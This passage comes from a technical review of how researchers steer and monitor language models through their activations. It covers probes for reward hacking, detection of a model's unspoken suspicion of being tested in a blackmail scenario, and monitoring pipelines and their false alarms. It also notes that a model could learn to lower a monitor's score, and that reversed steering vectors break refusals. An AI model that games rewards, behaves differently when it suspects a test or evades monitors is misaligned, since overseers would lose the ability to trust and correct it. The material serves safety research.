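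The feature responds mainly to the formatting around a tool call. In the published example, the prompt lists some tools but contains no clear request, and the model asks what the user wants. When the feature is amplified, the model instead makes up a request to split a list of numbers and calls the right tool for it. This counts as a success in the scoring. One direction can therefore start the tool-calling routine, but nothing in the example suggests that it controls the model's decision about when a call is needed.

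The capability also extends beyond the dedicated features. Amplifying 38 features common to both models gave 62.5 points. Passing the tool-trained model's activations through a crosscoder, with no steering, raised its rate of correct calls from 19% to 50% on average. This model may already be close to the boundary for calling a tool, in which case many different disturbances could push it across. Comparing the single feature with a random push of the same size would help show how special that feature is.

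### Choosing a square on a board

Tic-tac-toe has up to nine possible moves, and the right one depends on the whole board. Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece but had different best moves. They ran their trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on one board and replaced its activation at the answer position with the one from the other board. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model played the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. When the activation came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's move in only 12 cases.

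The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. Steering along the direction that separates X's turn from O's never made the model switch between their moves, at any of the six layers or strengths tested. Yet probes could identify whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. Very strong random pushes did disrupt the output, so the interventions were affecting the computation.

The middle layers may still matter to the move, because the researchers replaced the activation at only one position, and later layers could use attention to retrieve the original board from the rest of the prompt. The layer-25 result may only show when the information reaches the answer position. It also came from exchanging the whole activation, so it shows where the move becomes settled but not how many directions settle it. Repeating the exchange at that layer with 1, 2, 4 and more directions would answer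 that question.

The training results also show that the most prominent directions in a model's activations don't necessarily explain a change in its behaviour. During training, the model's rate of best moves rose from 8% to as much as 76%. At layer 12, whose turn it was became much less prominent in the activations, and the stage of the game became more prominent. Probes for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, scored 0.69 before training and 0.68 after it, where 0.5 is chance. Neither the most prominent directions nor the strategic directions tested explain the improvement.

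### Where a few directions are enough

The claim holds up best for broad choices between two ways of behaving. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for each of 20 patterns of behaviour, such as taking financial risks or obeying authority, and tested the directions on new scenarios that offered two sensible options. A single direction could shift the choice in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, though it gave clean control only at certain layers, often in the first half of the network. Directions computed from the models' final answers tended to cause unrelated changes, such as dismissiveness, while those computed from written reasons for each option did so less.

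Safety refusals, the choice of language and the start of a tool call seem to belong in the same group. Most of the evidence comes from pushing activations along a direction, and as the cone example showed, a direction that can push a model across a boundary is not necessarily enough to locate that boundary. The evidence is strongest for language choice, because the same two directions separated the languages around different activations.

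The claim that a switch depends on only a few directions fails, or has not yet been confirmed, where the behaviour depends on detailed content. The maze solver needed a different vector for each position of the cheese, and nobody has found a small set of directions that determines a tic-tac-toe move. The claim also fails when one label covers several behaviours, as "refusal" does, and when researchers assume that a judgment and the matching action share a boundary. None of these studies fully tested a single behaviour by taking gradients at many boundary points, exchanging activations in new situations, and comparing the results with those for random subspaces and the whole activation.

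## Detecting a switch and predicting it in advance

A monitor can give useful warnings even if nobody knows how many directions a boundary depends on, because it only needs a score that changes with the margin. How good the score has to be depends on whether the monitor must detect a switch that has already happened, warn that one is near, or estimate its probability long before.

Detecting a switch means finding which side of the boundary an activation is on. Researchers usually score this by the detection rate (the share of real switches that set off an alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary steps that do).

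To tell that a switch is near, we need to know both the distance to the boundary and the speed towards it. At step 4, the delivery robot's margin is 0.28 and falling by 0.18 per step, so it should reach zero in about 1.6 steps. The robot changes its choice between steps 5 and 6. A robot with the same margin but a steady battery would carry on delivering, so a short distance alone doesn't mean that a switch is coming. A common score for this task is the AUROC (or AUC), which here measures how well a predictor separates moments just before a switch from moments that no switch follows.

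Further ahead, a monitor can only estimate a probability, because the words that random sampling will pick can't be known in advance. The natural target is the share of possible continuations in which the behaviour occurs, and researchers score an estimate by its distance from that share.

### Forecasts from unfinished reasoning

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on four models that write out their reasoning before answering: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. They used six sets of prompts, each of which could lead to one of two behaviours. In three sets, the model chose between two listed answers, one of which favoured immediate reward, wealth or the model's own survival. In the other three, it wrote freely, and the researchers checked whether it complied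 with a request it might refuse, obeyed an instruction planted in the material it was given, or sided with a user whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, 23% to 88% of prompts produced both behaviours, depending on the model and the prompt set. To find out when the model settled on one behaviour, they cut each answer after every sentence, generated ten new endings from each cut, and recorded the share that showed the behaviour.

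In one example, DeepSeek had an estimated 70% chance of complying with a request after it began "Okay, so I need to", and a 40% chance after "Alright, so I need to". Kortukov and colleagues take this as a sign that minor differences in wording can matter a great deal. But each estimate comes from ten endings, which are too few to establish an effect in a single case. If both openings had the same true probability of compliance, near one half, they would still differ by at least three endings out of ten about a quarter of the time.

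Generating so many endings is too slow for a model in use, so the researchers trained a linear probe to estimate the share from a middle-layer activation at the end of each sentence. They used separate sets of 100 examples for training and testing. The estimates were typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice prompts and by 0.1 to 0.2 on the others. In every case, they were more accurate than a random guess or the average of the data. Some of the error comes from the labels, which are each based on only ten samples. When the true probability is one half, even a perfect forecast would differ from such a label by 0.12 on average.

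When the probes had only the easier task of predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not, they were right between 64% and 91% of the time, and more than 70% of the time in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. These percentages overstate the probes' predictive ability where one behaviour dominates. In the steering tests described below, gpt-oss-20b without steering complied with only about 16% of the requests it might refuse, so always predicting refusal would have been correct about 84% of the time.

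Steering vectors usually come from finished answers. To test whether a probe trained on such answers can also forecast behaviour, Kortukov and colleagues trained an otherwise identical probe only on activations from final answers. It forecast all six behaviours much worse during the reasoning, although the gap narrowed towards the end and disappeared in the answers. They conclude that models represent a coming behaviour differently from one that is already in the text.

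That may be right, but the second probe was also applied to text unlike its training data. Reasoning differs from answers in style, and once a model is writing its answer, the probability of the behaviour is usually close to 0 or 1. A probe trained only on answers therefore has few training examples of the uncertain cases that matter earlier.

### Choosing sentences by their forecast

Kortukov and colleagues then used the forecasts to steer the model without editing any activations. At each step the model writes several candidates for its next sentence, a small nonlinear probe scores them, and the model continues from the one with the highest or lowest forecast. This probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one. The table shows how often DeepSeek produced each behaviour.

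| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers immediate reward | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| Prefers wealth | 15.1% | 43.1% | 81.2% |
| Prefers its own survival | 22.6% | 47.0% | 78.1% |
| Complies with a request it might refuse | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Obeys a planted instruction | 28.2% | 61.6% | 82.1% |
| Sides with a user in the wrong | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |

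The method moved every behaviour in the intended direction in all four models, though sometimes only slightly. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, steering down lowered the preference for wealth from 7.7% to 6.3%.

These results suggest that the probe's forecasts draw on the course of the reasoning, and not only on which requests a model tends to refuse, which could be enough to score well on new prompts. The candidate sentences all continue the same prompt and the same reasoning, so a probe that responded only to the topic would score them almost equally, and choosing among them would change little. Part of the effect may still come from recognising a choice rather than predicting it, because the selection continues into the final answer, where the candidates may already state different choices.

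The researchers compared their method, choosing sentences, with ordinary steering along the difference between average activations. For DeepSeek, they considered only steering strengths that made less than an additional 10% of answers unusable. Within that limit, choosing sentences had a stronger effect on three behaviours, a similar effect on the preference for wealth, and a slightly weaker effect on refusal and on siding with the user. Ordinary steering raised the text's perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, in 9 of 12 tests, while choosing sentences raised it in one.

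In gpt-oss-20b, ordinary steering was stronger than choosing sentences for three behaviours and ruined almost every answer for the other three. Choosing sentences also made some answers unusable: 15% of DeepSeek's when pushing it to side with the user, and 18% of gpt-oss-20b's when pushing it towards wealth. It also takes more computation, because the model has to write several versions of every sentence and discard all but one.

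### A signal that climbs before a change of category

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, used a test from psychology to study switches that are only a word or so away. They asked five models (Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) to name as many animals as they could, and collected 100 lists from each. People and language models both tend to name a few related animals, such as sea creatures, and then jump to another group, such as pets. The researchers counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it.

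These switches are small, but they are frequent and easy to label, which makes them good for testing forecasts. Gemma-2-9B changed category at 29% of the animals it named, so a typical run within one category lasted three or four animals.

The researchers reduced each activation to its first 30 principal components and trained a logistic regression to distinguish switches from continuations. The regression predicted switches in Gemma-2-9B with an AUC of 0.72 at the best layer, using only the activation at the token just before the next animal. Detecting a switch from the activation at the new animal itself gave a best AUC of 0.87. No category appeared in both the training and test data, so the regression could not just learn that whales, for example, tend to come before a switch. Some of the prediction error is unavoidable, because the models sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and the next animal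 was often still undecided.

The regression weights define one direction in activation space. As a model named more animals from the same category, its activations moved steadily further along this direction until the model switched categories. This climb resembles the rising activity that Wispinski and colleagues found in an agent about to leave a food patch. The climb alone doesn't show that the model was approaching a boundary, because a count of the animals named since the last switch would also rise.

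Steering provides better evidence. Adding a multiple of the direction at layer 26 raised Gemma-2-9B's rate of switching from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.07. In all five models, steering at the most effective layers had clearly different effects from a random perpendicular push of the same size. Pushing towards a switch worked more consistently than pushing away from one, which had less effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A lower rate of switching may partly reflect repetition, since in one steered list that stays mostly among farm animals and pets, the model names the cow and the goat four times each.

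This direction is shared across many categories, as the low-dimensional claim requires. But a logistic regression always produces a single direction, so the result doesn't show that one direction is enough.

A separate analysis suggests what the models may be responding to. Leckie and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation inclines a model to say, and listed the 25 strongest at each point. As a model used up the animals on this list that belonged to its current category, it became more likely to switch. In every model tested except Qwen, this predicted switches better than the number of animals left in the category as a whole. (Llama-3.2-3B had no ready-made lens, so the researchers left it out.)

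Words for other categories, such as "water", also grew stronger before a switch. At the switch, the word for the new category peaked and the others dropped sharply. The researchers suggest that the categories compete and that the strongest one determines which category the model moves to next, much as the two goals seem to compete in the maze solver.

They also steered models towards chosen categories. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with the average direction for a category's animals, the next animal it named belonged to that category in 68% of trials, compared with 45% when they steered with a word for the category itself, such as "water". The first result comes from layer 40 of 42, where steering towards certain words changes those words' scores almost directly. The second comes from layer 32 and is more informative, because the category word was not one of the animals the model had to name.

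### Reading activations for signs of cheating

Developers usually monitor an agent by having another language model read its actions and written reasoning. This works less well if the agent leaves out the important parts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been using its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make agents possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected.

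Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this trend as a reason for Anthropic's researchers to work on monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey also wants to catch unwanted behaviour as it happens, in both training and use, and to explain incidents afterwards, which often requires knowing what the model was computing when it acted.

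One target for such monitors is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the test that determines its reward without doing the task its developers intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found it in 50% to 96% of runs by three openly available models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. The examples include copying a solution from memory, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. Some of the runs counted as reward hacking may therefore contain suspicious reasoning but no forbidden act.

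Goodfire's researchers found a direction that accompanies this behaviour by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial examples of code, then built probes to detect it. According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, and they work well beyond their training data, which matters because the training examples were much simpler than an agent's real work. A developer could use the probes to pause a run while the agent is still cheating, or to find and repair tasks that can't be completed honestly.

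To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that activates it most strongly. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another describes a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to recover later. Goodfire presents these passages as evidence that the direction represents a real concept and is not an accident of the training examples. But the direction also responds to text that merely describes cheating, so an agent reviewing someone else's dishonest code might trigger a false alarm.

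A signal that accompanies cheating is also useful mainly for recognising it. To show that the probes can predict cheating, researchers would have to measure how far the score rises before the first dishonest step and how often it rises in runs that stay honest.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model may behave better when its activations represent the situation as a possible test. Its behaviour could then switch when that representation fades, with nothing in its written reasoning to explain why. Researchers can use probes to look for a representation they already have in mind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed by Anthropic.

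A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. One receives a single activation and writes a short text about it. The other, which keeps only the earlier layers, estimates the activation from that text. Both copies first train on summaries of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first copy for texts that let the second estimate the activation accurately. After training, the estimates account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations.

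This training doesn't directly reward true statements, and the texts often contain false ones. Given a passage about Korean history, for example, an NLA may name a historical source that isn't in the passage. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair. In the published example, the model does not blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning doesn't mention a test. But the NLA's text includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

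To measure such suspicion more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as suspicious if the text for any of those tokens expressed a belief that the model was being tested. More than 5% of responses were suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, none of the responses stated a suspicion. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 sessions in which Anthropic staff used Claude for programming, and both were about designing evaluations.

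Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measurements changed in the expected direction. Steering Opus 4.6 towards awareness of being tested raised the share of suspicious responses on all six evaluations tested, and steering it away lowered the share. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise.

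Readers can compare the percentages but should not treat them as probabilities, because checking more tokens would give more chances of finding suspicion. The method can also miss suspicion that the model expresses openly. On the blackmail test, the model expressed suspicion in its written reasoning in more responses than the method flagged, probably because the method checked only 50 of the thousands of tokens in each response.

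These checks concern only the suspicion itself, but a small experiment on a related belief does show an effect on behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number. The researchers took the NLA's text for one token at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned the difference between the original and edited texts into a steering vector. Adding this vector at that token made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. An unspoken belief about the reward can influence which of two behaviours a model chooses, at least in a toy case. The researchers caution that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

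NLAs also gave early signs of an actual switch. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such cases, one each in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the NLA's texts referred to the eventual language well before the model began writing in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed this to champagne. They traced the behaviour to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

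This is the kind of advance warning a monitor would need. But the researchers chose all five cases because the language had switched, so the cases don't show how often similar references appear when a model goes on to answer in English.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent makes one dangerous switch in every 1,000 steps, and a monitor detects 90% of switches and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary steps. Over 100,000 steps, the monitor detects 90 of the 100 switches and gives 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are real. The table shows how that percentage changes with the false-alarm rate if the detection rate stays at 90%.

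| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

This monitor is far better than the forecasts described above. If the scores before switches and before ordinary steps follow bell curves of equal width, its 90% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUC of about 0.995. Under the same assumption, an AUC of 0.72 gives a detection rate of about 7% at that false-alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.87 gives about 23%. With one switch in 1,000 steps, less than 1% of alarms would be real at an AUC of 0.72, and about 2% at 0.87.

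The same forecast can be useful where switches are common. If 29% of steps are switches, as in Gemma's lists of animals, about 73% of the alarms from the monitor with an AUC of 0.72 would be real, although it would still miss most switches. Reward hacking is even more common in Goodfire's tests. When half of all runs involve it, a monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms is correct 99% of the time it raises an alarm. That figure could badly mislead a developer about how the monitor would perform on a model that rarely reward hacks.

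False alarms also add up over a long task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step task has an 87% chance of at least one. A monitor that stops the agent at every alarm would interrupt most tasks of that length in which the agent behaves honestly.

One remedy is to run a low-compute check on every step and more careful checks only on the steps it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal use that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewer model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, people. In the worked example, suppose a second check also detects 90% of real switches and passes 1% of false alarms. It would keep 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. It would also examine only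 1,089 steps instead of 100,000.

Probes suit the first stage because they need little compute. In a model with 14 billion parameters and 5,120 activations at each layer, a linear probe adds about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token to the roughly 28 billion the model already performs. An NLA may write several hundred tokens about a single activation, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to monitoring every step.

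A second check helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If a probe and a reviewer both flag any discussion of cheating, the reviewer will confirm many of the probe's false alarms. A second check also can't recover switches the first one missed, so each added stage lowers the overall detection rate.

### Topics, unfamiliar data and outside events

The two programming sessions that Anthropic's method flagged were about evaluations, and the text that most activates Goodfire's direction is about cheating. In both cases the signal follows a topic, which often accompanies the behaviour of interest but isn't the same thing. A fair test has to hold the topic constant while the behaviour varies. Data like Kortukov and colleagues' allow this, because the same prompt leads to both behaviours and the researchers know the probability of each after every sentence. Scoring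 a probe separately within each prompt would show how well it predicts the behaviour when the topic stays the same.

A probe can also fail on unfamiliar data. The probe trained on final answers had trouble even with reasoning that the same model wrote in response to the same kinds of prompt, and an agent's work varies much more. Leckie and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their results extend to ordinary prose, to other kinds of search, such as looking for a solution to a problem, or to much larger models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

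Using a probe to choose sentences creates data that is unfamiliar to the probe. The more candidates the model writes, the more likely it is that one scores well only because the probe has misjudged it. Kortukov and colleagues therefore measured the final behaviour as well as the probe's score, and found that more candidates made the steering stronger. Developers would need the same check if they trained a model against a monitor, because the model could learn to lower the monitor's score without changing its behaviour.

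Forecasts can also fail because of events outside the model. In the tests with planted instructions, the instruction was in the prompt from the beginning, so the model's activations could reflect it from the first sentence. An agent that browses the web may not encounter such an instruction until step 300. Its activations at step 299 would not reveal what the next page contains, although they might show how readily the agent would obey.

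### Whether language models slow down before a switch

In a recurrent network, slower recovery from small disturbances can warn that a stable state is about to vanish. None of the experiments on language models described so far measured recovery at different distances from a switch. The climb that Leckie and colleagues found is a different signal. The delivery robot's margin gives the same kind of warning without slowing, because it moves steadily towards zero with no stable state to hold it back.

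An experimenter could look for slowing by adding the same small push at several points before a known switch, for example after the first, second and third animal in a run. After each push, the experimenter would have the model write many continuations and count how many words passed before the probability of a switch returned to its usual course. If the current behaviour were becoming less stable, recovery should take longer after pushes closer to the switch.

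A push can affect later tokens only through the words it changes or through activations that attention can still reach. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with the generated words held fixed. If the slowing disappeared, it would have come from the text rather than the activations, and someone who read only the text could detect it just as well.

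## Using the boundary to prevent or cause a switch

A developer who knows which direction matters for a switch can move activations along it to keep a model on one side of the boundary or push it across. Earlier sections described several interventions that caused a switch, including the edit that redirected the maze solver and the method that aimed for a language's basin. An intervention meant to prevent a switch should usually do nothing, because the model behaves normally most of the time.

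### Four ways to move an activation

Let *v* be a direction, *h* an activation and α the steering strength.

| Form | New activation | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | *h* + α*v* | always |
| Conditional addition | *h* + α*v* if *h* passes a test, otherwise *h* | only when *h* passes the test |
| Scaled addition | *h* + *g*(*h*)α*v* | more strongly when *h* seems to need it |
| Capping | *h* + max(τ − *v*·*h*, 0)*v* | only when *v*·*h* is below the threshold τ |

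The scale *g*(*h*) may be a probability, or it may grow with the distance from *h* to a boundary. Capping is the special case in which the push is just large enough to raise the projection to τ.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The model behaves normally when the projection is above 2, and the developer sets τ to 4 to leave a margin, and α to 3. An ordinary activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Fixed addition moves it to (6.8, 7.4), with a projection of 10, even though the model was already behaving normally. Capping leaves it unchanged. If the activation drifts to (3, −1), the projection is 1 and the behaviour has switched. Both methods then add 3*v* and give (4.8, 1.4), with a projection of 4.

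The next table adds a larger drift and the other two methods. Here, conditional addition acts when the projection is below 4, and the scale is 1/(1 + exp(*v*·*h* − 4)).

| Projection before | Fixed | Conditional | Scaled | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 7.14 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.86 | 4 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 4 |

Only capping moves the last activation back across the boundary at 2. Conditional addition also creates its own jump, because it moves a projection of 3.9 to 6.9 but leaves one of 4.1 unchanged.

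Replacing max with min turns the cap into a ceiling. A ceiling of 0.5 on the delivery robot's *a*, which rises as the battery drains, would keep the robot's margin of 1 + *b* − 2*a* from ever falling below *b*. The robot would keep delivering until the battery was flat, because a cap blocks sensible switches as well as harmful ones.

### Capping against persona drift

The main test of capping concerns persona drift, in which a chatbot slides from its usual helpful character into another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation across the roles it fully adopted.

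Steering along this axis can cause a switch. Qwen, when told to act as an economist, normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When pushed away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, so the same axis can cross more than one boundary.

To study drift without steering, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection stayed in the assistant's range in conversations about coding or writing. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that the position depends mainly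 on the latest message. This looks more like a policy responding to its current input than like hysteresis, although each message also depended on the conversation so far.

Distance from the assistant end made harmful replies more likely but did not determine them. The projection during a role-playing first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful replies, so the boundary between harmful and harmless replies depends on more than this one direction.

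Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projections from a large sample of assistant and role-playing responses. They capped activations at every token in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%.

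The researchers chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The threshold was also close to the assistant's average projection, so many ordinary activations must fall below it and receive a small push, even if the benchmark scores hardly change.

Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations with capping switched on and the user messages unchanged. In one, Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it identified the messages as signs of serious distress. Such replays can't show how a real user would have responded to the changed replies.

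### Letting the content set the strength

Capping uses one direction both to detect a problem and to correct it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separated the two jobs. Their method replaces *h* with

(1 − g)·h + g·T(h),

where *T* is any existing steering method and *g* is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is a logistic regression that estimates whether the activation comes from text that needs steering. For toxic language, the researchers trained one gate per layer on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

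They compared the gate with three earlier methods. CAST steers only when an activation is similar enough to a stored pattern, MERA scales the push by the distance to a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a push towards refusal that varies with the input. The table gives the lowest toxicity (in percent) each method reached without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by more than 3%.

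| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Fixed vector with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

The gate made the same vector more effective in all three models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the MMLU score fell from 74.2 to 73.0 with the gate and to 73.1 without it, so at these settings the gate lowered toxicity further with about the same loss of knowledge.

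In a harmless example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. The fixed vector turned the story into a discussion of computer code, whereas the gated version, at twice the strength, continued the story. When the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit but produced a passage about text files, which shows that gating doesn't guarantee a sensible result once steering begins.

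### How a small part of a vector can reverse its effect

Steering vectors often push behaviour the wrong way on some inputs. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the curvature of a behavioural loss. This loss is the negative log probability of a first word that signals the wanted behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". Its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector form a matrix *H*, and *u*ᵀ*Hu* is the curvature along a direction *u*. They call the directions of greatest curvature *sharp* and those of least curvature *flat*. They used the 15 sharpest directions, in spaces of 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions.

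Sharp directions are closely related to the decision boundary. For a choice between two words, the main term of *H* is the average over inputs of p(1 − p)∇m∇mᵀ, where *p* is the probability of the wanted word and ∇*m* is the gradient of the margin. Curvature therefore tends to be high along directions in which the margin changes fast.

This explains how a small component can outweigh the rest. In one of the Llama vectors, the sharp part made up 2.6% of the squared length. If the whole vector has length 1, the sharp part has length √0.026 ≈ 0.16 and the remainder has length 0.99. Suppose the margin rises by 1 per unit along the remainder and falls by 20 per unit along the sharp part. The whole vector then changes the margin by 0.99 − 20 × 0.16, or about −2.2. A 20-fold difference in slope means a 400-fold difference in curvature, which is within the range of 50 to 3,727 measured for the ratio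 between the most and least curved directions. Azizi and colleagues add that later layers amplify sharp directions differently for different inputs, so the same push may help on one prompt and harm on another.

Sharp parts made up 1% to 5% of the squared length of the vectors in the study. Steering along the sharp part alone made the unwanted first word more likely than the wanted one in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, task and layer. Random vectors did the same in 60% to 86% of cases in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp parts are above 86%. The evidence that sharp parts cause more reversals than random vectors is strong for some results, such as refusal and flattery in Llama, but weak for most of the Mistral results.

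Subtracting the sharp part from a steering vector is more clearly useful. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons of complete answers. Ordinary vectors meant to strengthen refusal instead lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 36–44% and Llama's from 62% to 24–52%. The cleaned vectors raised the rates to 88–98% and 74–76%, respectively. Reversing the sign of the faulty vectors worked less well than cleaning them. On flattery, cleaning only reduced the damage steering did to honesty.

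The curvature theory doesn't fully explain this success, because *H* describes the first word and cleaning barely changed the first word's probabilities. The benefit appeared over whole answers, where small differences can compound. The cleaned vector also worked better when the researchers reversed it to break down refusals. Qwen then failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests, compared with 68% for the reversed original.

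### Changing the state or only the output

A successful push may change something that the model goes on to use, or it may only bias the output. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, devised a test to distinguish the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at a written bit so that it represented the opposite value, without changing the text.

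If the edit changes the state, the model should apply the next move to the new value. It did so 80% of the time in the first version of the task and 91% in the second, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the experimenters changed the next move, the result changed to match. Editing one direction was enough for the full effect in the first version, and editing two was enough in the second.

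They next examined function vectors, made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task from examples. Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and Llama translated English into Spanish. Each test began with a prompt whose examples had scrambled answers. They measured how far an edit at the last token moved the margin towards the right answer, and compared this with the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at the edited layer and every later one.

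| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama. It changed the answer without recreating the state in which the model normally gives that answer. Subtracting the vector again a few layers later removed its specific effect, so it had not created a self-sustaining state. In Qwen, equally long vectors made for other purposes worked about as well.

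The experiment covers one favourable task and layer per model, and the natural state may be spread over several tokens or layers. Still, whether an edit changes the agent's state or only makes an output less likely matters for preventing a switch. Suppose an agent is about to delete some files because its activations record that the user has agreed. Editing that record should affect every later step that relies on it. Making the word "delete" less likely leaves the record in place, so the agent may use a different command or try again when the intervention stops. To tell these edits apart, developers can change the circumstances after the edit and check whether the agent's next steps follow from the edited state.

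### Steering agents compared with prompting them

An alternative to editing activations is to tell the model what to do. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on agents that must call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool exists. Follow-up success means the model asked or declined correctly and then made the right call once it had what it needed. The multi-turn test uses 600 longer conversations in which the agent's tool calls actually run.

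| Success rate | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up, no steering | 13.00% | 2.00% | 20.50% |
| Follow-up, prompting | 24.50% | 20.75% | 45.25% |
| Follow-up, best steering method | 18.25% | 4.00% | 26.50% |
| Multi-turn, no steering | 8.33% | 3.00% | 0.50% |
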